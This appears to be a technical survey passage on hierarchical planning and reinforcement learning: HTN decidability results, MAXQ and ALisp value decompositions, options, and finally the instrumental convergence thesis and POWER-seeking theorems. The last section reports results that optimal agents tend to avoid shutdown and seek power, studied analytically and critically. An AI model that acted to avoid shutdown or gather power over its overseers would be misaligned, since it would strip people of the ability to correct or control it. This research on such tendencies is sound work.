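HTN planning is undecidable in general, which means no program can determine, for every problem, whether a plan exists. It is semi-decidable, so a program can find a plan whenever there is one, but it may search forever when there isn't.

Geier and Bercher's version of the proof uses two tasks that run side by side. Each generates a string of symbols from its own grammar, and the preconditions force the two to take turns and match symbol by symbol. A plan exists only if both grammars can produce the same string, and no program can decide that for every pair of grammars.

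Sharing doesn't remove this difficulty. Alford and colleagues observe that in the original version of the proof, the tasks within each string have a fixed order and the two strings have no task names in common, so the planner can never merge two tasks. Sharing also doesn't make planning harder in general. A program can still list every finite sequence of steps and merges until it finds one that empties the network, so planning with sharing is also semi-decidable.

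Insertion does make the problem decidable. Suppose that, while breaking down a task, the planner meets another task of the same name further down. Geier and Bercher cut out the loop between the two and insert directly whatever actions the plan still needs from it. What remains can't be very deep, so if there is any solution, there is one with at most

b^|C| · (2^|L| + 1)

tasks, where b is the number of tasks in the largest method, |C| is the number of compound task names, and |L| is the number of facts. With b = 3, four compound tasks and five facts, the limit is 81 × 33 = 2,673. A program can check every network up to that size and then stop.

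The table gives the results that Alford and colleagues prove or cite, for problems with a finite list of true-or-false facts.

| What the planner may use | Difficulty of deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| Tasks, with or without sharing | Semi-decidable |
| Goals with a partial order | Semi-decidable |
| Tasks and goals, with insertion | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Tasks and goals, with insertion and sharing | PSPACE-hard and in NEXPTIME |
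| Goals only, with insertion | PSPACE-complete |

PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. NEXPTIME contains those that a program could solve in exponential time if it always guessed correctly. A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at least as difficult as anything in the class, and "complete" if it is also in the class.

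The exact complexity of planning with both insertion and sharing is an open question, though Alford and colleagues conjecture that it is PSPACE-complete. The proof that planning with insertion alone is NEXPTIME-hard relies on an exponential number of unordered tasks. A planner that merges duplicates at every opportunity never has that many compound tasks ready at once, so part of the difficulty may come from duplication.

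Recent work has moved the line between decidable and undecidable problems without insertion. Zhang and Bercher (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Planning for Recursive Primitive Task Networks*, start from problems in which no network contains more than one compound task. These problems are decidable but Ackermann-complete, a complexity class named after a function that eventually outgrows any fixed tower of exponentials. They show that planning remains Ackermann-complete even with a single compound task and two methods, one that stops and one that adds a block of actions and repeats. If each repetition has to wait for the previous block to finish, planning is PSPACE-complete or easier.

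Tang and Bercher (2026), in *Symmetries and Other Variations of “End-Recursive” HTN Problems*, found a sharper boundary between decidable and undecidable planning. If every method has at most one compound task, and that task always comes after the method's actions, planning is PSPACE-complete however many compound tasks the problem starts with. The same is true if the compound task always comes before the actions. But if some methods put it first and others put it last, planning is undecidable, even when the problem starts with only two unordered compound tasks. Planning with this mix of methods remains PSPACE-complete if the problem starts with only one compound task, whose order relative to any other initial tasks is fixed.

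The robot's day also begins with two unordered tasks. Merging would not help the planner in Tang and Bercher's construction, because the two tasks have no action names in common. The robot avoids that planner's difficulty because its methods for deliveries and photographs never lead back to themselves. Zhang and Bercher note that problems without such recursion are NEXPTIME-complete, so a program can always settle them, though perhaps not quickly. Oates's translation preserves this restriction and several others, so the known limits also hold for methods with the stricter preconditions. For easier cases, *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* gives conditions under which a polynomial-time result for networks of actions extends to networks with compound tasks.

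### Obligation, cost and value

None of these results involves the value of a task. The plan includes a charge because a method lists it, and each charge is equally compulsory whether one method lists charging or ten do. Subtasks have no weight in such a planner, so having many parents can't give one too much weight, but its total cost can still be too high. In the earlier example, the agent that reasoned tree by tree subtracted the cost of charging twice when the robot would charge only once. Here the robot actually charges twice and incurs the cost each time.

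Marginal value is also harder to apply to compulsory tasks. A subgoal that the agent can ignore never has negative marginal value, but a compulsory task can. If the battery is already full and the only method includes charging, the task makes the plan worse by adding an unnecessary charge. If the battery is flat and the charger breaks, there is no plan, and the HTN lacks the information needed to calculate how much that loss matters.

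When actions have costs, sharing can change which methods the planner should choose. Suppose a charge costs 3 and each errand then needs a drive costing 2. The robot can also hand the parcel to a courier for 4 and order the photographs from a drone company for 4, neither of which needs a charge.

| Delivery | Photographs | Cost without merging | Cost with merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge and drive | Charge and drive | 10 | 7 |
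| Charge and drive | Drone company | 9 | 9 |
| Courier | Charge and drive | 9 | 9 |
| Courier | Drone company | 8 | 8 |

Without merging, the robot should stay in its dock, at a total cost of 8, but with merging it should do both errands itself, at a total cost of 7. Merging therefore raises the marginal value of charging from 0 to 1, even though the battery and the errands are the same. A planner that picks the cheapest method for each errand separately won't find the merged plan, because outsourcing an errand costs 4 and doing it costs 5. A planner that starts with the courier and the drone company and tries changing one method at a time won't find it either, because either change alone raises the total cost from 8 to 9.

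More generally, a robot that already has a charge saves 2 by doing an errand itself instead of paying somebody else. Without merging, charging is worthwhile only if it costs less than 2, but merging raises that limit to 2n when n such errands share the charge. Each parent adds only its own saving of 2 to the value of the shared charge.

If the owner insists that the delivery come first, the two charges can no longer merge. The cheapest plan is again to use the courier and the drone company, at a cost of 8, although a single charge would still power both drives. If "battery charged" were a subgoal instead of a task, the planner could release the second occurrence and the cost would be 7 again. Whether the planner accounts for a shared subgoal's value can therefore depend on whether it uses tasks or goals.

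Some goal-network planners do assign numbers to subgoals. Chan, Roberts and Nau (2025), in *Hierarchical Goal Networks for Probabilistic Planning*, extend goal networks to actions with uncertain outcomes. Their planner uses simulations to estimate how good each action or method is for each subgoal separately, then picks the action or method with the highest weighted sum of these estimates. Their simplest rule gives a weight of 1 to every subgoal that is ready and 0 to the rest, and they leave better weights to future work.

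This sum has one term for each occurrence of a subgoal. If being at the site and having the camera running both require a charged battery, "battery charged" can be ready twice, and the program counts it twice even though only one job depends on it, the same double counting as in the path sum. The double counting didn't show up in the paper's tests because their subgoals were strictly ordered, so only one was ready at a time. The extra weight also lasts only until the robot has charged, since the program then releases both occurrences.

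Withdrawing a task is harder than adding one because Alford and colleagues' rules include no step for it. Suppose the planner has merged the two charging tasks and the owner then cancels both errands. If a program deletes the two drives but leaves the merged charging task in the network, the robot still has to charge, because only an empty network counts as solved. The merged task keeps its place in the order but has no record of the methods that introduced it. Oates's version of decomposition keeps a chain of ancestors for every task, which a program could use to find what to delete. With merging, the program would have to keep both chains and delete the charging task only after both errands were cancelled.

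## Formal results: dividing value between a subtask and its callers

A planner that merges two charging tasks keeps no record of which errands needed the charge, but a learning agent can keep that record numerically. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 1999) presents the MAXQ method, in which each subtask appears once in the hierarchy, however many larger subtasks call it. The agent stores the reward earned during the subtask separately from the reward each caller can still earn afterwards.

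### The taxi task

Dietterich's main example is a taxi on a grid of 25 squares, four of which are marked. A passenger waits at one marked square and wants to go to a marked square, possibly the same one. The taxi can move one square north, south, east or west, pick the passenger up, or put the passenger down. Every action has a reward of −1, and delivering the passenger adds 20. Trying to pick up or put down the passenger in the wrong place has a reward of −10. The episode ends with the delivery.

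The designer supplies the hierarchy. The whole job, Root, can call two subtasks, Get and Put. Get drives to the passenger and picks them up, and Put drives to the destination and puts them down. Both drive by calling Navigate(t), which takes the taxi to marked square t using the four moves. The result is a DAG in which Navigate has two parents. *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, a shorter paper by Dietterich, requires every MAXQ hierarchy to be a DAG.

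Get and Put share a skill but not an execution, since the taxi makes a separate drive for each. MAXQ also allows shared executions. Each subtask has a termination condition, and the agent can't call a subtask whose condition already holds. If two errands could both call "charge the battery", the robot would not recharge for the second while its battery was still full. A goal-network planner gets the same result by releasing a goal that is already true.

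### Splitting the value of a call

Suppose that subtask i is running and, in state s, it calls a child subtask a. Let Q(i, s, a) be the total reward that the agent expects from this moment until i ends. If the child takes N steps, we can split the total at the moment when the child finishes:

Q(i, s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴺ⁻¹r_N] + E[γᴺr_{N+1} + …]

The first expectation is the value of running the child, V(a, s). The second is the completion value, C(i, s, a), which covers the rest of the parent subtask. So

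Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

To calculate the completion value, the agent averages over the states s′ in which the child might end and the number of steps it might take:

C(i, s, a) = Σ P(s′, N | s, a) · γᴺ · Q(i, s′, πᵢ(s′))

Here πᵢ is the policy of subtask i, which determines what i calls next. V is the expected immediate reward for a single action, and for a larger subtask it is the Q value of the child its policy selects. The caller i appears in C but not in V, so the value of running Navigate from a given state is the same for Get and Put.

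Suppose the taxi is four moves from the passenger, the destination is six moves from there, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). The taxi takes 12 actions, including the pick-up and the put-down, so the episode is worth 20 − 12 = 8.

When Get calls Navigate, the drive is worth −4 and the completion value is −1 for the pick-up, so Get is worth −5. When Put calls Navigate, the drive is worth −6 and the completion value is 19 (20 for the delivery minus 1 for the last action), so Put is worth 13. At the start of the episode, Root's completion value for calling Get is also 13, because only Put remains after Get, so Root is worth −5 + 13 = 8.

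We can split the same 8 more finely at the taxi's first move. The move itself is worth −1, the rest of Navigate −3, the rest of Get −1, and the rest of Root 13. This sum follows a single path through the graph, the chain of calls now in progress. Each term covers a different stretch of time, so no reward is counted twice, whereas a path sum can count one twice. Dietterich proves that the MAXQ sum gives the exact value of any policy that fits the hierarchy.

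### When a caller's reward changes

Suppose the reward for a delivery rises from 20 to 30. Put's completion value for calling Navigate rises from 19 to 29, and Root's completion value for calling Get rises from 13 to 23. The two drives are still worth −4 and −6, and Get's completion value for calling Navigate is still −1. A six-move drive would still be worth −6 even if a hundred subtasks called Navigate.

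If the delivery reward falls to zero, the episode is worth −12, so a taxi that could stay in its garage for a reward of 0 should stay there. The values stored at Navigate would not bias the taxi towards driving, because they never included the delivery reward.

The agent has to learn these numbers, though, so they lag behind any change. Each time a child finishes in a new state s′, the agent moves the stored completion value part of the way towards its latest estimate:

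C(i, s, a) ← (1 − α) · C(i, s, a) + α · γᴺ · V(i, s′)

In his main taxi experiment, Dietterich set the learning rate α to 0.25, so each update removes a quarter of the error. After a reward is cancelled, the change must also spread from the value of the put-down action to that of Put and then to that of Root. In the meantime, the taxi may keep driving to earn the cancelled reward.

If Root can call charging directly, MAXQ gives the values we derived earlier for the robot with two errands. Charging has a value of −3 and a completion value of 10 + 6 = 16, for a total of 13. The completion value is the gross value of the charge when the robot has no other source of power. If the robot also has a spare battery pack, and fitting it has a value of −4, the completion value of charging is still 16, but the choice at Root is between totals of 13 for charging and 12 for fitting the pack. The marginal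 value of charging is the difference, 1. MAXQ doesn't store marginal values, but an agent that picks the best call at Root still acts on them.

### What a shared subtask can ignore

Since the value of a drive doesn't depend on the caller, Navigate's completion values can leave out facts that matter only to its callers. The taxi task has 500 states: 25 positions for the taxi, five for the passenger (four marked squares and the taxi itself) and four destinations. With four possible targets and four moves, Navigate would need 500 × 4 × 4 = 8,000 completion values to cover every state separately. But the best route depends only on the taxi's position and its target, so 25 × 4 × 4 = 400 are enough.

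Root needs only 16 completion values for calling Get, one for each combination of pick-up and destination, because Get always leaves the taxi at the pick-up square. This saving requires no discounting; otherwise a longer drive would shrink the later rewards, and the taxi's starting position would matter again. In total, these savings reduce the number of stored values from 14,000 to 632. An ordinary learning agent without a hierarchy needs 3,000, one for each action in each state.

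Some rewards are hard to assign to one level. Dietterich adds a fuel tank to the taxi, with a penalty of 20 for running dry. The reward for a move now depends on the fuel left, so Navigate would have to keep track of fuel, even though fuel shouldn't affect the choice of route to a given square. He has the designer split the reward by hand. Navigate accounts for the −1 per move, and Root accounts for the penalty and decides when to call a new subtask, Refuel. He left automating this split to future research.

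### One policy for every caller

A policy is hierarchically optimal if no other policy that fits the hierarchy collects more total reward. It is recursively optimal if each subtask collects as much reward as it can before it ends, given the policies of the subtasks below it. Dietterich proves that MAXQ's learning algorithm converges to a recursively optimal policy, as long as the agent keeps trying every action, reduces its learning rate at a suitable pace, and breaks ties in a fixed order. Ties matter because two equally good ways of doing a subtask can leave its caller in different states.

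A recursively optimal policy can be worse than a hierarchically optimal one when a subtask can end in more than one way. In Dietterich's example, a robot has to leave a room by one of two doors and reach a goal in the next room, and each move has a reward of −1. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. The subtask Exit ends at either door, so its best policy is to use the nearer one. If the robot starts two moves from the lower door and four from the upper, it leaves by the lower door and reaches the goal in eight moves, instead of the six it would need through the upper door.

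Recursive optimality can also undervalue a shared subgoal. Take the earlier case of two errands worth 2 each and a charge worth −3, and suppose that only the errands can call charging. Each errand can end with its job done or abandoned. Neither errand justifies the charge by itself, so the robot abandons both. An agent that keeps a separate goal tree for each errand makes the same mistake.

The designer can correct it by letting Root call charging directly, as Dietterich does with Refuel. Root then compares a penalty of 3 with a completion value of 4. In general, the subtask that decides whether to charge must run long enough to include every benefit of the charge.

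### Pseudo-rewards

A designer can also correct the robot's choice of door by adding pseudo-rewards, which are numbers attached to the ways a subtask can end. If the upper door has a pseudo-reward of −2 and the lower door −6, the robot compares −4 − 2 = −6 for the upper door with −2 − 6 = −8 for the lower, and chooses the upper door. With these values, the recursively optimal policy is also hierarchically optimal.

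But the right pseudo-rewards depend on the caller. If another errand has its goal near the lower door, its values are reversed, and no single pair of pseudo-rewards suits both errands. The designer could write two copies of Exit and let each caller use its own, but the agent would then have to learn two policies for leaving one room. Or the designer could set both pseudo-rewards to zero. The robot would then always use the nearest door. Both errands could reuse that policy, but each would sometimes need the other door.

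Dietterich suggests a compromise in which the agent adjusts the pseudo-rewards as it learns, using a running average of each ending's value to the caller. If the two errands are equally common, both doors average −4, and the robot goes back to using the nearer one. If the first errand is three times as common, the averages are −3 and −5, and the robot will walk up to two extra moves to use the upper door. A caller's influence on a shared policy therefore grows with how often it calls the subtask and how much it loses when the robot uses the wrong door, but that influence is limited to how the robot carries out the subtask.

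MAXQ learns two completion values for each call, to keep a subtask's pseudo-rewards from affecting its value to its callers. The agent uses the value that includes pseudo-rewards to choose actions inside the subtask, and the value without them to calculate what the subtask is worth to its callers. In most of his experiments, Dietterich gave successful endings a pseudo-reward of 0 and all other endings a large penalty, such as −100. If callers counted that penalty, they would be avoiding a loss that never occurs. Reward shaping, in which a designer adds bonuses to the main reward, does not separate rewards between levels in this way.

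If a subtask's ending is badly chosen, the agent can still fail to reach its top-level goal. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the designer ends the second room's subtask when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares a door is closer than the goal, so the robot walks back into the first room. There Exit sends it into the second room again, and it goes back and forth forever, even though each subtask ends successfully every time. The designer can fix this by counting only the goal as success in the second room.

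### Exit values

*State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Andre and Russell, 2002) lets subtasks ignore parts of the state while preserving hierarchical optimality. The designer writes a program in ALisp, a version of the Lisp programming language that can leave some choices open, and the agent learns how to make those choices. On two variants of the taxi task, the agent learned better policies faster with this method, and it could transfer skills from one problem to another.

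Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, describe the three parts of an ALisp value:

Q(ω, u) = Q_r(ω, u) + Q_c(ω, u) + Q_e(ω, u)

Here u is the choice, and ω combines the state of the world with the program's current position, including all its unfinished calls. Q_r covers the reward while the agent carries out u, and Q_c covers the reward from the rest of the current subtask, so they correspond to V and C in MAXQ. The exit value, Q_e, covers the reward after the current subtask ends. For the robot choosing a door, Q_e is −2 at the upper door and −6 at the lower one. The agent learns these numbers, so the designer doesn't have to guess them.

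The drawback is that Q_e can depend on almost anything that matters later. When the taxi decides which way to turn, Q_e includes the rest of this passenger's journey and, in the version of the task that Marthi and colleagues use, all future passengers too. If Navigate's values had to account for every such detail in Dietterich's task, it would need to store 8,000 of them again instead of 400.

The agent often doesn't need Q_e. If a subtask will end in the same state whatever the agent chooses, Q_e adds the same amount to every choice and can't change which one is best. Navigate meets this condition because it always ends with the taxi at its target and everything else unchanged, so Get and Put can share one driving policy without any loss. Adding a fuel gauge breaks the condition because the remaining fuel depends on the route. A delivery robot's battery charge breaks it for the same reason.

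By the same reasoning, callers can share a policy for a subtask with several exits if the differences between the exit values are the same for each caller. Suppose one errand has exit values of −2 and −6, and another gives 10 more reward on arrival, so its exit values are 8 and 4. Both should use the same policy for leaving the room. An errand with exit values of −6 and −2 needs a different one. Raising the reward for a parent goal therefore doesn't change how the robot should carry out the subtask, unless the increase depends on how the subtask ends.

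Marthi and colleagues' agent learns how likely each choice is to lead to each exit state, so it doesn't have to store Q_e. When a subtask starts, the agent takes the caller's current values for those exit states and averages them using these probabilities. It can leave out any variable that the subtask doesn't affect or that makes no difference to the caller. In their example, a taxi driver who owns shares can ignore the stock market when choosing a street, even though it may affect how well off she is at the end of the trip. Callers that want different exits still need different policies, but the agent no longer has to learn a separate set of exit values for every detail of the world.

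They tested this on a six-by-six grid with two passengers who paid different amounts. The recursively optimal agent performed slightly worse than the two hierarchically optimal ones. It took higher-paying passengers to remote places too often, because it ignored how far the taxi would then be from its next passenger. The loss was small in this task, but it can be much larger where a subtask's endings differ more in value.

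### MAXQ on the fickle taxi

Dietterich's own taxi experiment used a harder version of the task. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to each side with probability 0.1. Once the taxi had picked up the passenger and moved one square away, the passenger changed destination with probability 0.3. He compared Q-learning, which has no hierarchy, with three versions of MAXQ, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

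All the MAXQ versions did better than ordinary Q-learning at first, because the hierarchy prevents useless actions such as trying to put down a passenger who isn't in the taxi. But when each subtask used the full state, MAXQ took longer to converge than ordinary Q-learning. When irrelevant facts were left out of each subtask's state, MAXQ matched the best hierarchical policy after about 40,000 actions, and ordinary Q-learning needed roughly twice as many. So most of the benefit came from leaving the callers' circumstances out of Navigate's state.

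Ordinary Q-learning eventually did better than the best hierarchical policy, because that policy responds slowly when the passenger changes destination. Navigate runs until the taxi reaches its target, even if the passenger no longer wants to go there. Suppose the old destination is five moves away, the new one is three moves away, and the two are eight moves apart. The taxi makes 13 moves instead of three. The subtask outlasts the goal that justified it because the agent doesn't reconsider its choice until the subtask ends, not because the old destination has gained value.

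The remaining version of MAXQ fixed this by reconsidering more often. Before each move, the agent evaluates every chain of calls from Root down to a single action, takes the action at the end of the best chain, and then starts again from Root. Dietterich at first let the agent follow a subtask for up to 500 actions before reconsidering, then lowered the limit by 10 after each episode until it reached 1. Performance dipped during this change because the agent needed completion values for states where it had never had to choose before. Performance then recovered and became optimal.

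Dietterich also tested MAXQ on a maze devised by Leslie Kaelbling, with 100 squares, any of which could be the goal. The agent travels via 12 landmarks, so routes to many goals share the subtask of reaching a given landmark. MAXQ learned roughly three times as fast as ordinary Q-learning when its subtasks ignored irrelevant facts, but more slowly than Q-learning when they didn't. Its final policy took about one more move than Q-learning's, even when the agent reconsidered at every step.

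### Option values

The options framework of Sutton and colleagues keeps a single value for each option in each state, under one reward function. The value of an option o is the reward while it runs plus the value of the best option available when it stops:

Q\*(s, o) = E[r + γᵏ · max over options o′ of Q\*(s′, o′)]

Here r is the discounted reward during the option, k is the number of steps it takes, and s′ is the state where it stops. The option's value includes everything the agent expects to earn later, so it combines the three parts that ALisp separates. The table shows this for the taxi's two drives in the episode worth 8, at the start of each drive.

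| Part of the value | Drive to the passenger | Drive to the destination |
|---|---|---|
| The drive itself | −4 | −6 |
| The rest of the calling subtask | −1 | 19 |
| Everything after the calling subtask | 13 | 0 |
| Total, which is the option's value | 8 | 13 |

For the robot with two errands, charging is again worth 13 as an option, but a single total doesn't show how much of that comes from each errand. If the delivery reward changes from 20 to 30, the value of one drive rises from 8 to 18 and the other from 13 to 23, and an agent that stores only totals has to relearn both. Everything a MAXQ agent has stored about Navigate itself remains correct.

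An agent that plans with options can avoid much of this relearning. For each option, it stores a model that predicts the reward along the way and the state in which the option will stop. Sutton and colleagues give an agent options for walking to the doorways of a four-room building, and the agent uses the same models to plan routes to two different goals. A new goal changes the agent's calculated values but not the models. Successor features similarly separate predictions of what an agent will encounter from how much those encounters are worth.

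Options also raise the problem of several exits. To teach an agent a doorway option, Sutton and colleagues assign a subgoal value of 1 to the target doorway and 0 to the other ways of leaving the room. These values have the same role as pseudo-rewards and don't depend on why the agent wants to go through the door. Sutton and colleagues also let an agent interrupt an option if, at any step, choosing again has a higher value than continuing. A taxi that did this, with values that reflected the passenger's new destination, would turn round as soon as the passenger changed their mind.

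### Value that continues past the subgoal

The taxi's job ends with the delivery, so Root can add up everything that follows a subtask. Many agents instead pursue one goal after another indefinitely. Murphy (2026), in *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL*, describes an agent that chooses its own goals in order to earn reward from its environment, and decides for itself when it has finished each one. He distinguishes two ways of valuing a goal g. The segment value, V_g, counts nothing after the agent finishes g. The continual value, W_g, also counts what the agent can earn afterwards:

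W_g(z) = max over a, d of E[ r + γ · ((1 − d) · W_g(z′) + d · H(z′)) ]

Here z is the agent's internal summary of its situation, a is its action, and d is 1 if it declares the goal finished and 0 if it carries on. H(z′) is the value of the best goal the agent could choose next. The reward r includes a penalty for declaring a goal finished when it isn't. Replacing H with zero and γ with 1 gives the segment value.

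Murphy describes two actions that complete the current goal for the same reward, but one leaves the agent close to many valuable goals and the other leaves it stuck. The two actions can have the same segment value, but the first has a higher continual value. For example, suppose our robot can charge at a dock in the middle of town or at one on the edge of the county, for a reward of −3 either way. It can then earn 16 from its errands if it starts from the dock in town, but only 10 from the remote one because of the extra driving. Without discounting, the segment value of charging is −3 at both docks, while the continual value is 13 at the dock in town and 7 at the remote one.

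An agent that chose goals by their segment values would never charge if it could stay put for 0, since charging earns nothing by itself. With continual values, a subgoal gets credit for every goal it makes easier, including errands that may arrive later, in proportion to their probability. The agent would value a hub state the same way. The credit depends on the later goals, so if the company cancels both errands and no more will come, H should be zero at both docks, and once the agent has updated its estimates, charging at either dock is worth −3 again.

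## Theorems and simulations: do subgoals useful for many goals attract value?

The dock in the middle of town was worth more than the remote one because of the errands the robot had or expected. We can also ask what a subgoal would be worth to an agent whose goals we don't know. The instrumental convergence thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized, holds that a few subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with so many final goals that intelligent agents will probably pursue them whatever else they want. If so, we could predict, before anyone sets an agent's goals, which shared subgoals will attract value.

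J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* separates two claims within this thesis: that having certain things would be useful to most agents, and that pursuing them would be rational. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his ends, but he doesn't try to become one because he values the time more. Similarly, a full battery would help a robot with almost any errand, but driving to the charger may still not be its best action.

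### Averaging over possible goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure the usefulness of a state by averaging its optimal value over many reward functions. They call the result POWER:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[ V\*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ]

V\*_R(s, γ) is the total discounted reward an agent can expect from state s if it acts optimally for the reward function R. E averages over a probability distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent gets it whatever it does next. Later steps have a total weight of γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average reward per step.

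Suppose the robot's world has four places: a depot, a customer's door, a building site and a ditch. From the depot, the robot can stay or move to any other place in one step. From the door or the site, it can stay or return to the depot. Once in the ditch, it can never leave. Each place has its own reward, which the robot earns for every step it spends there, and we draw the four rewards independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1.

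In the ditch, the robot gets the same randomly drawn reward forever, so POWER there is 1/2. From the depot, it can go to the best of the four places and stay. The expected maximum of n uniform draws is n/(n + 1), so the depot's POWER is 4/5. From the customer's door, the robot can reach the site or the ditch only through the depot, and the delay matters more to a short-sighted robot. Averaging over the random rewards gives the door a POWER of 3/5 + (1 + γ + γ²)/15.

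| Place | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Customer's door, or the site | 0.674 | 0.781 | 0.798 |
| Ditch | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

POWER measures how good a state is to start from, not how long an agent will stay there. The depot is a hub state and has the highest POWER, but a robot that starts there and knows its rewards will stay only if the depot has the highest reward, which happens one time in four.

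Whether the robot should use POWER also depends on who doesn't know the goals. POWER is the right value to use if the robot has to choose where to wait before it learns its rewards. If it already knows its rewards R, it should use V\*_R, and POWER only describes what an observer who doesn't know them should expect.

### What the theorems prove

The figures in the table depend on uniform rewards. If the robot earned a reward only in the ditch, POWER would be 1 in the ditch and γ at the customer's door. Turner and colleagues therefore prove results about "most" reward functions, in a special sense. They start with any reward function, or any distribution over reward functions, and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. A claim holds for most reward functions if, whichever function or distribution they start with, at least as many reassignments support the claim as contradict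 it.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this kind of counting with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the game can end with a ghost catching the player, with a cherry or with an apple, and the three endings have utilities 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The ghost is the best ending in two of the six possible orders, and a fruit is best in the other four. Avoiding the ghost is a shared subgoal of getting either fruit, so most of the orders favour it.

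Turner and colleagues' general theorem compares the sets of futures available from two states. Each future describes how often a policy visits each state, with later visits counting for less. If swapping some pairs of states turns every future available from state s′ into one available from state s, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions of rewards. In the robot's world, the only future from the ditch is to stay there forever. Swapping the ditch with the customer's door turns this into staying at the door forever, which the robot can do from the door, so the door has at least as much POWER as the ditch for most distributions of rewards.

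By a similar theorem, if the futures after action a include a copy of those after action a′, then a is optimal at least as often as a′ under most reassignments. The theorem applies only if the agent must take one of the two actions now to reach any of the states that follow them.

Matching the futures exactly is difficult because the timing has to match too. For agents that maximise long-run average reward (γ = 1), only the patterns of states they can settle into matter. Turner and colleagues show that such agents tend not to settle in any particular state if they could settle in at least two others. Many models represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. With rewards drawn uniformly at random, our robot would settle in the ditch one time in four.

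An action that leads to higher POWER isn't always optimal for more goals. Suppose a one-way road runs from village A to B to C, and the robot can stay in any of them. From a junction, it can drive to A or take a direct road to B. For a very patient robot with uniform rewards, POWER is 3/4 at A, where three villages are still available, and 2/3 at B, where two are. But A has the highest reward only one time in three. Otherwise the direct road is better because it gets the robot to the best village sooner. Turner and colleagues give an example with the same figures and call seeking POWER a detour in such cases.

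Their theorems assume that the agent acts optimally and observes the whole state. Turner and Tadepalli drop the first assumption. They consider any decision rule with adjustable settings, such as a utility function or the reward used in training. They call a rule retargetable from one set of outcomes A to another set B if permuting its settings can switch its choice from A to B. If n permutations each make the switch, and all the resulting settings are distinct, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. For example, a rule might take a number from 1 to 6 and choose the ghost only for 1. Five permutations switch its choice, so settings that avoid the ghost outnumber those that don't by five to one. A rule that always chooses the ghost isn't retargetable, because no permutation changes its choice.

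An agent can show such a tendency without valuing anything. A rule that picks one of the three Pac-Man endings at random gets a fruit two times in three, and Turner and Tadepalli count it as retargetable. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, they compare one opening action, moving down, with the other four. A rule that picks the action with the highest immediate reward favours the group of four, but only because the group is larger. The extension covers many more kinds of agents but provides less evidence about whether a shared subgoal has gained value inside them.

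### Simulations on grids

In 2022 Edouard Harris, with help from Simon Suo, computed POWER in grid worlds, where the agent can stay in its cell or move to a neighbouring one. The program gave every cell an independent reward between 0 and 1, found the optimal policy for each set of rewards, and averaged the values. Harris repeated this for discount factors from 0.01, which gives the agent a short planning horizon, to 0.99, which gives it a long one.

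On a three-by-three grid, POWER was highest in the centre. For a very short-sighted agent, this follows from the number of cells within one move, including its own. The agent can reach five cells from the centre, four from the middle of an edge and three from a corner, so POWER is close to 5/6, 4/5 and 3/4 respectively.

In a maze, a short-sighted agent had the most POWER at junctions, less in corridors and the least at dead ends. Its POWER was about the same at every junction. A far-sighted agent's POWER was concentrated in a few cells near the middle. Harris compares two junctions that both offer four immediate choices. From the first, the agent may need at least ten steps to reach its best cell, while from the second it never needs more than seven. A far-sighted agent therefore has more POWER at the second junction, but the difference hardly matters to a short-sighted one. On an irregular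 grid of 220 cells, POWER also shifted from local junctions to central cells when the agent was more far-sighted.

This concentration is relative, because Harris scaled the colours in each frame of an animation to that frame's highest and lowest values. He notes that POWER rises in every cell as the horizon lengthens. The differences between cells become small. Turner and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can move either way between two states in one step, the POWER of those states differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, neighbouring cells therefore differ by at most 0.01. In the grid of nine cells, POWER approaches 9/10 everywhere as γ approaches 1.

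If we undo the averaging and compare total future rewards, neighbouring cells differ by at most γ, however far ahead the agent plans. This is less than the largest reward for a single step. A central cell saves the agent a few steps, and a longer horizon doesn't make those steps much more valuable.

When the robot can't return, a longer horizon adds much more value to avoiding the ditch than to standing in the middle of a grid. The depot's total future reward exceeds the ditch's by an average of 2.7 at γ = 0.9 and 29.7 at γ = 0.99. This gap grows because of the extra rewards the robot can still earn, and the growth doesn't violate the upper bound on a subgoal's marginal value.

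Discussing the results, Harris suggests that an agent should first gain POWER by moving to a junction and then lose it by moving to its goal. He proposes recording POWER along the agent's route to test this. This would help distinguish an agent that uses hubs from one that has started to value them for their own sake, because only the second has a reason to stay at a hub when a better destination is available.

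### From possible goals to actual goals

Averages over possible goals depend on how those goals are distributed. Tarsney (2025) shows in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that this is true even when all outcomes are treated alike. In a version of his example with three outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other two with probability 1/2 each. Another position lets it raise the probability of any single outcome to 3/5, leaving the other two at 1/5 each.

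Suppose two outcomes have utility 1 for the agent and the third has utility 0. The agent then expects utility 1 from the first position and 4/5 from the second. If only one outcome has utility 1 and the other two have utility 0, it expects 1/2 from the first position and 3/5 from the second. So even if every outcome is equally likely to be the odd one out, we can't predict the agent's choice without knowing whether one or two outcomes have utility 1. Tarsney proves that for this reason no complete ranking of situations by power can predict choices for every such distribution of goals.

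The count also depends on how the designer divides the world into states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the single shutdown state in one of Turner and colleagues' examples with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave. The agent might do nothing there except count sheep, but if Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

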